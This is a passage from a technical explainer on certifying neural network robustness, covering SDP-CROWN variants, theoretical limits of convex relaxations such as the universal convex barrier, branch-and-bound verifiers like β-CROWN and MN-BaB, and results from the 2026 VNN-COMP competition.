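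SDP-CROWN's geometric loss comes from enclosing the pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Suppose a layer computes z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ on the disc of radius 1. The reachable pairs form a thin, slanted ellipse, where z₁ − z₂ is at most 0.2. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius √2, where z₁ − z₂ can reach 2. The box around the ellipse gives almost the same bound, so the circle hardly helps.

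Affine-image SDP-CROWN keeps both the ellipsoid for x and the equation z = Wx + b, so it preserves the slanted ellipse. In the first layer, this ellipse describes the pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the only geometric loss comes from earlier layers.

SDP-CROWN's functional loss comes from reusing α-CROWN's slopes, which suit a box. A different slope may give a tighter bound on a smaller set, so the new method optimises the slopes freely.

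Keeping the equation adds computation, because the verifier must ensure that a large matrix built from the weights is positive semidefinite. The new method uses a test that takes less computation, called diagonal dominance. A symmetric matrix passes if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Some positive semidefinite matrices fail this test. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 5) fails in its first row, but passes if we first double the first row and the first column, giving rows (4, 4) and (4, 5). The method therefore optimises such scaling factors too. Every matrix that passes is positive semidefinite, so the bound stays valid. The test takes particularly little computation for convolutional layers, where most of the entries are zero.

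### Results on unregularised networks

The table compares certified accuracy on five networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation. The best earlier method was the original SDP-CROWN on four of the networks and, on CNN-A-Adv, BICCOS, which adds linear constraints to case splitting. The last method column shows results with branch and bound added, with a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network, ℓ2 radius | Best earlier | Affine-image | With branch and bound | Ceiling |
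|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, normal training, 0.15 | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, normal training, 8/255 | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 13.5% (123 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

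The paper's abstract gives the gains in certified accuracy as 17% to 57.5%, and 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound, meaning percentage points. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, for instance, certified accuracy rose from 33% to 90.5%. The Lipschitz baseline certified nothing on any of the five networks.

Results for the adversarially trained MNIST network also suggest that Lipschitz regularisation may no longer be worth the loss of accuracy. The network's certified accuracy is 96.5%, which is higher than the regularised network's 87.5% accuracy on unperturbed images with the same architecture. The radii differ (0.25 and 0.3), but the regularised network's certified accuracy could not exceed 87.5% at any radius.

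All five networks are small, with at most about 6,200 ReLUs. The method currently supports only ReLU networks. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version of the bound for ℓ∞ balls, but they test only ℓ2 balls.

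## Is there a limit that no convex relaxation can pass?

Every relaxation described so far is loose on some network. But different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation that is loose on one may be exact on another. Take the function that is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between −1 and 3, IBP bounds the left-hand network by [0, 3] − [0, 2] = [−2, 3]. In the right-hand network, the inner ReLU's output lies in [0, 3], so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−2, 1] and its output in [0, 1]. The final interval is also [0, 1], which is exact.

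To judge a relaxation rather than a particular network, we can ask which functions some network can represent such that the relaxation bounds that network exactly. Baader and colleagues require exact bounds for the same network on every box of inputs, which is much harder to achieve than exact bounds on a single known box.

### Three points that defeat IBP

IBP bounds can be arbitrarily close to exact for a suitably chosen network. Baader and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are within that tolerance of the function's exact range on every box in the region.

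*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), however, uses three points on a line to show that IBP cannot always be exact. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three correctly at every radius below 1, beyond which the balls around them overlap. Written as the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it has an IBP lower bound of 1 − 2a on the ball of radius a around 0, so IBP can only certify radii below 0.5. Other networks do better, but no ReLU network of any depth or shape lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

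To see why, suppose such a network exists. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network has the same output at two different inputs, IBP's bounds include that output on some box strictly inside the smallest box around the two inputs. So there is an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which IBP's bounds include 0. IBP therefore fails at some radius below 1, which contradicts the assumption.

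Mirman and colleagues suggest that their result explains why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60% while standard accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain this gap, because the approximation theorem implies that IBP can certify all three points at radius 0.99 for some network, and at radius 0.999 for another.

Their theorem on networks with one hidden layer is stronger, because it leaves space between the balls. The points are at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly −1 or 1 at each. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP can't certify any one-hidden-layer network on 2/α + 5 or more such points (rounding 2/α up), which is 9 points at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1. Yet for any number of points, some one-hidden-layer network is robust at every radius below 1. The function has to alternate between rising and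 falling, and a ReLU that switches on to create one turn stays on for all the points beyond it. The slopes of these ReLUs largely cancel in the function, but IBP adds up their absolute values.

### Functions of one input

Baader and colleagues extended the question to the other common relaxations. The table shows whether every function of a given kind has a network that passes the strict test. All the functions are continuous and piecewise linear, with one input.

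| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint hull of a layer | yes | yes | yes |

IBP bounds increasing functions exactly because they are sums of steps like the one above. Every step is lowest at the left end of an input interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds gives the exact bounds of the sum.

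The triangle relaxation has an advantage over IBP for convex functions, such as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], IBP returns [0, 2], while the chords that bound the two ReLUs from above, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1, the true maximum. Any convex piecewise linear function is a linear function plus ReLUs with positive weights. Adding the weighted chords of these ReLUs to the linear function gives the chord of the whole function. A convex function reaches its maximum at an end of the interval, where the chord touches it, so the upper bound is exact. The lower bound is exact too, because the lower sides of the triangles follow the ReLUs.

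DeepPoly can also be exact for convex functions, but only on suitable networks. The function |x| also equals 2·ReLU(x) − x. With a lower slope of 0, DeepPoly bounds this version from below by −x, which reaches −1 on [−1, 1], although the true minimum is 0. The triangle is exact for both versions. More generally, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, with the linear part adjusted to match. For a function with ten bends, this gives 1,024 networks, and the triangle is exact on all of them. DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact on only one network of the corresponding form.

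A single hidden layer is enough to compute any function in the table. The output is then a linear function of that layer's values, so the layer's exact joint hull gives exact bounds for all of these functions.

### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation is inexact even for a function as simple as their maximum. One of the many networks that compute it is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the triangle gives this network an upper bound of 1.5, although its output never exceeds 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box, however many layers or neurons it has, and even with skip connections.

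The proof focuses on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the maximum switches between x₁ and x₂. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear regions, so somewhere on the diagonal there is a small square in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. In that square, all the unstable ReLUs depend only on x₁ − x₂. Baader and colleagues then collapse the network layer by layer into x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and show that no step loosens the triangle bounds. The collapsed network's upper bound is too high by half the side of the square, so the original network's bound is too high by at least as much.

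The maximum never decreases when an input grows, so evaluating it at two corners of a box is enough to find its exact bounds there. The failure therefore comes from the relaxation, not from any difficulty in the problem.

A joint relaxation passes this test. The convex hull over a neuron's inputs is exact for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on every box, because the output is linear in x₂ and the ReLU's output. But the relaxation must link the ReLU to the stable neuron that carries x₂. The k-ReLU framework groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one, so k-ReLU returns a bound of 1.5 for every k.

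Mao and colleagues extend the exact result to any number of inputs by nesting maxima, as in max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃). The inner maximum doesn't depend on x₃, so the two can still take any pair of values in a box, and the same argument applies.

### Why the best layer hulls still fail

These results are about finding one convenient network for a function, but a verifier has to work with whatever network it is given. Mao and colleagues show that no layer-by-layer relaxation is always exact.

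Their example is the earlier network with the two spikes, which returns |s − 1| + |t − 1| for inputs between −1 and 1, where

s = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and t = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

The output's true minimum is 1. If s and t are both positive, the output is 2 − s − t, which is at least 1 because s + t = −2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1. If either is 0, its term is already 1.

Now compare three real runs of the network with a state that the relaxation allows:

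| State | Input | Pre-activations | s and t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real run A | (−1, −1) | 2 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Real run B | (−1, 1) | −1 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| Real run C | (−1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Allowed by the relaxation | (−1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The allowed state's values up to and including s and t are the averages of those in runs A and B, so every convex relaxation of the first ReLU layer must include them. Its remaining values are those the network computes from s = t = 1. In a layer-by-layer relaxation, the later constraints must hold for every pair (s, t) still allowed, so they can't exclude this state either. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, even if the verifier computes the exact joint hull of all the neurons in each layer.

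### How large can the error be?

Theorem 3.3 of Mao and colleagues says that for any input region with flat sides and any number T, some network makes the best layer-by-layer bound wrong by at least T. One input is enough to prove it. For x between −1 and 1, let

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(x),

and let the output be 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − ½|. As x grows, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1), and the output never falls below T. But the average of the two ends of this path is (1, ½), where the output would be 0.

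The same function has a much more convenient network. For T = 1, the output equals

1 + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Both ReLU terms are at least 0, so even IBP gives the exact minimum of 1. On the original network, the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0. The way a network is built can therefore matter more than the tightness of the relaxation.

Multiplying the weights by a large T makes the error large, but it also stretches the function's true range. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which the computed range is arbitrarily many times wider than the true one. A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Let f be the original network with T = 1, and add a layer that computes ReLU(1 − f). Since f is never below 1, the new network always returns 0, so its true range has zero width. At the false average, however, f would be 0, so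 the relaxation's upper bound is at least 1.

### Relaxing many layers at once

The false average remains feasible because no constraint links the first layer directly to the last. Suppose instead that a verifier computes the exact hull of every window of r consecutive layers, counting affine maps and ReLU layers separately. If one window covers the whole network, its hull is the network hull and the bounds are exact.

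Mao and colleagues show in Theorem 4.2 that no smaller fraction is enough. Even when a window covers 90% or 99% of the layers, there are networks with arbitrarily large error. Their proof pads the network with layers that do nothing.

The spike network has five layers: an affine map and the ReLUs that give s and t, then an affine map, another ReLU layer and a final sum. To handle windows that cover 90% of the network, we can insert 55 identity layers right after s and t, which makes 60 layers in total and 54 in each window. A window that contains either of the first two layers then ends before the last three begin. Only the set of allowed values for s and t can pass from one part to the other, and this set still includes (1, 1), so the bound remains at most 0. For 99%, the same construction needs 595 identity layers in a network of 600.

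Since s and t are never negative, a layer of ReLUs can serve as an identity layer. These ReLUs are all stable, so a practical verifier could delete them first, and the padding would have no effect. The theorem covers relaxations applied to the network without such deletions. Tanh and sigmoid layers can't be removed this way, and for these activations Mao and colleagues build padding that preserves a false midpoint through every layer. With tanh, for example, the inputs −c, 0 and c become −tanh(c), 0 and tanh(c), so 0 is still the midpoint, and an affine layer can stretch the values back to −c, 0 and c.

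Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier. The network hull is itself a convex relaxation and is always exact, so the poster for their paper goes too far, taken literally, when it says that convex relaxations can't be complete verifiers even with arbitrary computational resources. The result rules out relaxations whose constraints span a fixed fraction of the network, below 100% and chosen before the network is known. The proof doesn't cover semidefinite relaxations that put every neuron into one matrix, because their constraints span the whole network. Those relaxations have other weaknesses, and in Zhang's tests they were never exact for two or more layers.

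Because verification is NP-hard, a fast relaxation that is always exact was already very unlikely. Theorem 4.2 shows that slow relaxations cannot always be exact either if their windows are shorter than the network, because the argument holds however much time is spent on each window.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues also prove a positive result. For any network and any input region with flat sides, there is another network that agrees with it on that region and that layer hulls bound exactly. The construction clips the output y to its true range. If m is the true minimum and n the true maximum, the new network returns

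m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

Every value of y that the network can actually produce lies between m and n, so clipping does not change the output. But the difference between the two ReLUs lies between 0 and n − m for any y. Because these inequalities are linear, they also hold throughout the joint hull of the two ReLUs, and the resulting output bounds are exactly m and n. On the spike network, where m = 1 and n = 2, the false state with y = 0 now produces an output of 1.

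This cannot be used for verification, because writing down the new network requires the bounds that the verifier is meant to compute. The main text of the paper and the poster describe a different idea, copying the input into every layer. Copying alone would not work for the spike network, because the relaxation would still allow the average of runs A and B, which would then include the input (−1, 0) along with s = t = 1.

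Mao and colleagues present the rewriting result as a contrast with single-neuron relaxations, which can't bound any network for the maximum exactly. But the two results use different tests. The impossibility proof for the maximum demands exact bounds on every box, while the clipped network is built for one region. On one region, even IBP can be exact if the clipping is nested:

n − ReLU(n − m − ReLU(y − m)).

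The inner ReLU clips values below m and the outer ReLU clips values above n, as in the step function at the start. For the maximum on the unit square, applying 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y)) tightens IBP's interval from [0, 2] to the exact range, [0, 1].

Joint relaxations have an advantage on the strict test because they pass it for the maximum function and for every piecewise linear function of one input. The clipping theorem doesn't show whether they pass it for all piecewise linear functions of several inputs.

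### Fewer cases to split

A verifier can also reach exact bounds by splitting the inputs into cases and bounding each case separately. Layer hulls are exact on a case if the set of reachable values stays convex from layer to layer. This always holds once every ReLU has a fixed state, because the network is then affine, but it can hold much earlier in the splitting.

The spike network needs only three cases: t off, t on with s off, and both on. This split removes the false average because runs A and B fall into different cases. A verifier that split until every ReLU was stable would need six cases, one for each of the network's on/off patterns.

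Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, layer hulls never need more cases than a single-neuron relaxation that keeps splitting until no ReLU is unstable. Their stronger claim, that single-neuron methods always have to go through every on/off pattern, can't be right if the verifier may stop as soon as its bounds are exact. For example, triangles are exact on |x| without any splitting, and on the three cases of the spike network. The weaker claim still holds, because a tighter relaxation can stop wherever a looser one can.

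For some networks, layer hulls need exponentially fewer cases than triangles. The nested network for the maximum of d inputs, for example, has 2ᵈ⁻¹ on/off patterns. Splitting its first ReLU decides which of x₁ and x₂ is larger and leaves two problems, each a maximum of d − 1 inputs. Triangles aren't exact on either, so the splitting continues until there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288 cases, while layer hulls are exact with one. The number of constraints in that single case grows linearly with d, so the verifier also saves an exponential amount of time.

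IBP can't find the exact maximum of x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) by splitting the square into a finite number of smaller boxes. The box in the top right corner, where x₂ runs from q to 1, has an IBP upper bound of 2 − q, which is above the true maximum of 1 for every q below 1. But IBP can still prove that the maximum is below 1.01 with a fine enough grid of boxes.

Mao and colleagues point out that having fewer cases doesn't necessarily make a verifier faster, because bounding each case with a joint relaxation takes longer.

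### Trained networks

The universal barrier is a worst-case result. The proofs show that bad networks exist by building them by hand so that the output is lowest exactly at a false average. They don't establish how often training produces such a network or how large the errors would be. Mao and colleagues don't measure either, and they note that finding the layer hulls of a large network would already take a great deal of computation.

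An inexact bound can also certify an input. If the margin were the spike network's output plus 0.1, its true minimum would be 1.1 and the layer hulls would give a lower bound of 0.1, which is still positive and so certifies the input. On the MNIST ConvBig network, the number of images PRIMA certified was within 29 of the maximum possible for any sound verifier. PRIMA's joint constraints are looser than exact layer hulls, so for that network and radius, the barrier can prevent certification of at most those 29 of the 1,000 images tested.

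The theorem shows that extra precision will never make a relaxation exact on all networks. It doesn't support the poster's practical conclusion that the result discourages giving up more speed for precision than current methods do. A verifier that certifies another hundred images may be worth the extra time, even if it fails on a network designed to defeat it.

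## Does splitting into cases remove the barrier?

No layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on every network, but complete verifiers can still get exact answers with branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, usually by fixing a ReLU as on or off, and bound the margin in each case separately.

### Splitting a ReLU

The triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 on f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the unit square. Splitting the ReLU into two cases gives the exact maximum, which is 1. If the ReLU is on, it returns x₁ − x₂, so f = x₁. If it is off, it returns 0, so f = x₂. Neither case needs a triangle, and the maximum of f is 1 in both.

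For a whole network, the verifier repeats the following steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the case is proved.
2. If it isn't, run the real network on the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. If the real margin is negative there, this input is an adversarial example and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU with input z and create two new cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Return to step 1 for each.

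The network has finitely many ReLUs, so the splitting must end. Once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the network is affine there and a linear program gives the exact minimum. With unlimited time, branch and bound therefore removes the barrier for ReLU networks. If the verifier runs out of time, the lowest bound among its current cases is still valid for the whole ball.

### How the number of cases grows

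Each split replaces one case with two, so the verifier ends up with 1,024 cases if every case needs 10 splits, and more than a million if every case needs 20.

With a tighter relaxation, the verifier can prove a case after fewer splits. If every branch needs three fewer splits, there are an eighth as many cases, so the total time falls as long as each bound takes less than eight times as long to compute. Real searches are less regular, since some cases need far more splits than others.

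Each split also achieves less on larger networks. It removes one of 10 triangles in a network with 10 unstable ReLUs, but only one of 2,000 in a network with 2,000. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason branch and bound becomes less effective on large networks and on networks not trained for certification.

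### Split constraints in β-CROWN

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for each case, because a linear program can include the condition z ≥ 0 directly and ordinary bound propagation can't. Consider g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1, whose true minimum is 0. In the "on" case, g(x) = 0.5x and x is at least 0, so the minimum is still 0. But CROWN minimises 0.5x over the whole interval and gets −0.5, at x = −1, which is outside this case.

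With a single input, the verifier could shorten the interval. In an image classifier, z depends on thousands of pixels, and the condition z ≥ 0 cuts off part of the input box at a slant, so the closed formula for the minimum over a box no longer applies.

Wang and colleagues, in *Beta-CROWN*, handle the condition with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0, which is an adjustable penalty weight. In the "on" case, the verifier subtracts βx from the expression. Since x is at least 0 in this case, the subtraction never raises the expression there, and the minimum remains a valid lower bound. The verifier can then minimise over the full interval:

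min over x from −1 to 1 of (0.5x − βx) = −|0.5 − β|.

This equals CROWN's bound of −0.5 when β = 0 and the exact minimum of 0 when β = 0.5. In the "off" case, the verifier adds βx instead.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds such a term for every split neuron when backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer. It then improves the multipliers β and the slopes α of the lower lines together by gradient ascent. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any step. With l and u fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with triangle relaxations and split constraints.

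The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose one ReLU has input x and is on, while another has input x + 0.5 and is off. No x satisfies both. The verifier can subtract βx for the first and add β(x + 0.5) for the second, which raises its bound by 0.5β. A large enough β makes the bound positive, so the verifier discards the case. CROWN without these terms can't detect such contradictions, so combining it with ReLU splitting does not give a complete verifier unless an LP solver checks for them.

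### Many cheap bounds or a few tight ones

Bound propagation runs on a GPU, which can process many cases at once. The table shows the results for 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network with 3,172 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour per property. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB computes actual bounds for the few most promising candidates.

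| Verifier | Average cases | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver, BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Active Set, BaBSR | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% |
| α-CROWN without split constraints | 119,523 | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 208,018 | 118 s | 3% |

The LP solver spent about 2.3 seconds on each case and β-CROWN with FSB about 0.6 milliseconds, so β-CROWN could process 200 times as many cases and still finish 20 times faster. Part of this advantage comes from hardware, since the LP solver ran on a CPU. Active Set, the GPU solver that uses the hull over a neuron's inputs, needed far fewer cases than β-CROWN but took longer overall. The last two rows differ only in the splitting rule, and the better rule roughly halved the time.

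Splitting with a loose relaxation also beat much tighter relaxations without splitting. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, *Beta-CROWN* reports a certified accuracy of 1% for CROWN, 43.4% for a semidefinite method, 44.5% for PRIMA and 70.5% for β-CROWN, which uses splitting. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 76.5%. β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image, compared with more than 20 hours for the semidefinite method.

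### Joint constraints inside the search

Still, a tighter relaxation can greatly reduce the number of cases. Suppose we want to prove that p + 2q is at most 4 for the earlier pair p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 5. Splitting p lowers the bound to 4 in both cases, while a joint constraint on p and q gives 4 without a split.

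Suppose a verifier has to prove that the total of 20 such pairs, each with its own inputs, is at most 80. Each pair in which p is still unsplit adds an excess of 1 to the bound, so a verifier that uses triangles has to split p in all 20 pairs, which produces more than a million cases. A verifier that uses a joint constraint for each pair needs only one case.

Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, MN-BaB, adds PRIMA's joint constraints to bound propagation with a third set of multipliers, γ, which gradient ascent adjusts along with α and β. MN-BaB also uses γ to choose the next split. A large γ means that a constraint strongly affects the bound, so neurons in that constraint get a high score. A second rule divides the expected improvement by the expected computing time, because splits in different layers can take very different amounts of work.

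Ferrari and colleagues report certification gains of up to 28% over earlier verifiers, with the largest benefits on networks that are hard to certify. Mao and colleagues later wrote that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but MN-BaB is an exception.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality added to a relaxation to remove part of it without removing any solution that matters. Mixed-integer solvers have long used cuts to shorten their searches. GCP-CROWN, from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, takes cuts from such a solver and applies them during bound propagation, again with multipliers. A cut can link neurons in any layers, so it can give tighter bounds than the single-neuron barrier allows.

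The solver that produces these cuts is a general-purpose one that does not exploit the structure of neural networks. BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), instead derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved. Let δ be 1 when a neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and suppose the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. Any adversarial example must then satisfy

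δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) + δ₃ ≤ 2.

If the proof still works with neuron 2 left free, the verifier can use the stronger cut δ₁ + δ₃ ≤ 1, which also helps in cases where neuron 2 is on. These cuts only have to hold for inputs in the ball that could violate the property. Ehlers's verifier used the same freedom.

### Clipping the inputs

β-CROWN usually computes l and u for the hidden neurons once, before splitting, and then keeps them. A split could tighten many of these bounds, but recomputing them for every case would take too long. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, tighten them using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

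In the earlier proof that the maximum of two inputs stays below 1.4 on the unit square, any violation requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.8. The verifier can therefore clip the square to the box where both inputs run from 0.8 to 1, and a new chord on this box proves the property without splitting.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. A simple formula gives the clipped box for each inequality, and the verifier then evaluates its existing linear bounds on the smaller box. In one of their examples, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, while recomputing all the bounds takes 10 seconds. Splits also provide inequalities, because if a case requires z ≥ 0, any linear upper bound the verifier has on z must also be at least 0.

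Complete clipping keeps the inequality as well as the box. In the example, the box alone allows x₁ + x₂ to be as low as 1.6, but the inequality requires it to be at least 1.8. With one inequality, the verifier finds a neuron's exact bound by choosing the best value of a single multiplier, which it can do by sorting. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round of these adjustments took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial LP solver Gurobi, stopped after 10 iterations, took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

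Clipping works especially well when a network has few inputs, because verifiers then split the input box instead of the ReLUs. On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping cut the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, since each case took longer. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Its clearest success was a stability property of a drone controller, which it proved in about 22 hours and more than a billion cases after α,β-CROWN had failed to prove it in three days.

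### What each method adds

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on the same networks. The first three rows give certified accuracy, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The last two give the share of properties proved in two competition benchmarks. No sound verifier could exceed the ceiling.

| Network or benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping + β-CROWN | Clipping + BICCOS | Ceiling |
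|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71% | 71.5% | 76% | 74% | 76% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42% | 47.5% | 48% | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47% | 49.5% | 51% | 49% | 51.5% | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | not tested | 60.5% | 63% | 65.5% | 84% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | not tested | 69% | 70% | 72% | 78.5% |

Cuts from the mixed-integer solver helped most on CNN-A-Mix, where they added 5.5 points, but the average time per certified image rose from 4 to 10.5 seconds. BICCOS added 5 points on the MNIST network and almost reached the ceiling. On the larger CIFAR-100 networks, clipping helped more than cuts, and combining the two worked best.

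### Choosing the next split

A verifier can also reduce the number of cases by choosing its splits better. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, March 2026) describes a splitting rule that starts from the input where the verifier's linear lower bound is lowest. If the real network is safe at that input, the negative bound must come from relaxation errors there, and the rule is designed to pick the neuron that contributes most to them.

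In their example, two neurons have the same influence on the output. Neuron A has an input between −2 and 18, and neuron B has an input between −4 and 4. At the point of failure, A's input is 8 and its chord allows an output of 9, an error of 1. B's input is 0 and its chord allows an output of 2, an error of 2. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error as splitting A, although a rule based on width would split A.

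The rule weights each error by its effect on the bound and ignores errors that don't lower the margin. Finding the point takes almost no extra computation, because each input is at one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Li and colleagues added the rule to α,β-CROWN and found that it reduced the number of cases and the verification time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### The 2026 competition

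Results from the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, show how far these methods have come. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. Ladner and colleagues describe a regular track with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, and an extended track with 6 benchmarks and 245 problems. Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine, usually with a single GPU. The table shows the regular-track results of the top five tools and of SuperSimple, which came ninth. The maximum score was 2,400.

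| Tool | Main methods | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, splitting, cuts | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | Clause learning, as in satisfiability solvers | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Star sets, refined in stages | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
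| SuperSimple | PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

CORA, Bright and n2v placed sixth to eighth, and ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate ranked below SuperSimple. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also came first and second in the extended track. The AI coding agent Claude Code wrote Vibecheck over two months, under the direction of two researchers.

SuperSimple's results indicate how much splitting matters. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties. These two benchmarks exclude properties that plain CROWN could prove, which makes the contrast larger. On a malware benchmark that doesn't exclude them, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

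Scores also depend on avoiding wrong answers. NeuralSAT solved almost as many problems as PyRAT but received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to catch unsound verifiers.

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Where problems in a benchmark have different time limits, the table gives the average limit.

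| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| CORA, image classification | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
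| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Certifiably trained networks | not listed | 6 min | 38 of 60 |

Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, when some problems took days and others never finished. Three tools can now solve every one of these problems within two minutes.

α,β-CROWN left 209 regular-track problems unsolved, and 190 of these come from the last five rows of the table. Size alone does not explain the failures, because VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some of its problems change only a few pixels, which keeps most ReLUs stable. The transformers contain smooth functions such as softmax, which splitting can approximate more closely but never make linear. Branch and bound is therefore complete only for networks built from piecewise linear functions.

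ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result is hard to check because the benchmark's designers had removed most inputs with known adversarial examples, so an unsound tool would rarely be caught. ACT also received ten penalties on two other benchmarks.

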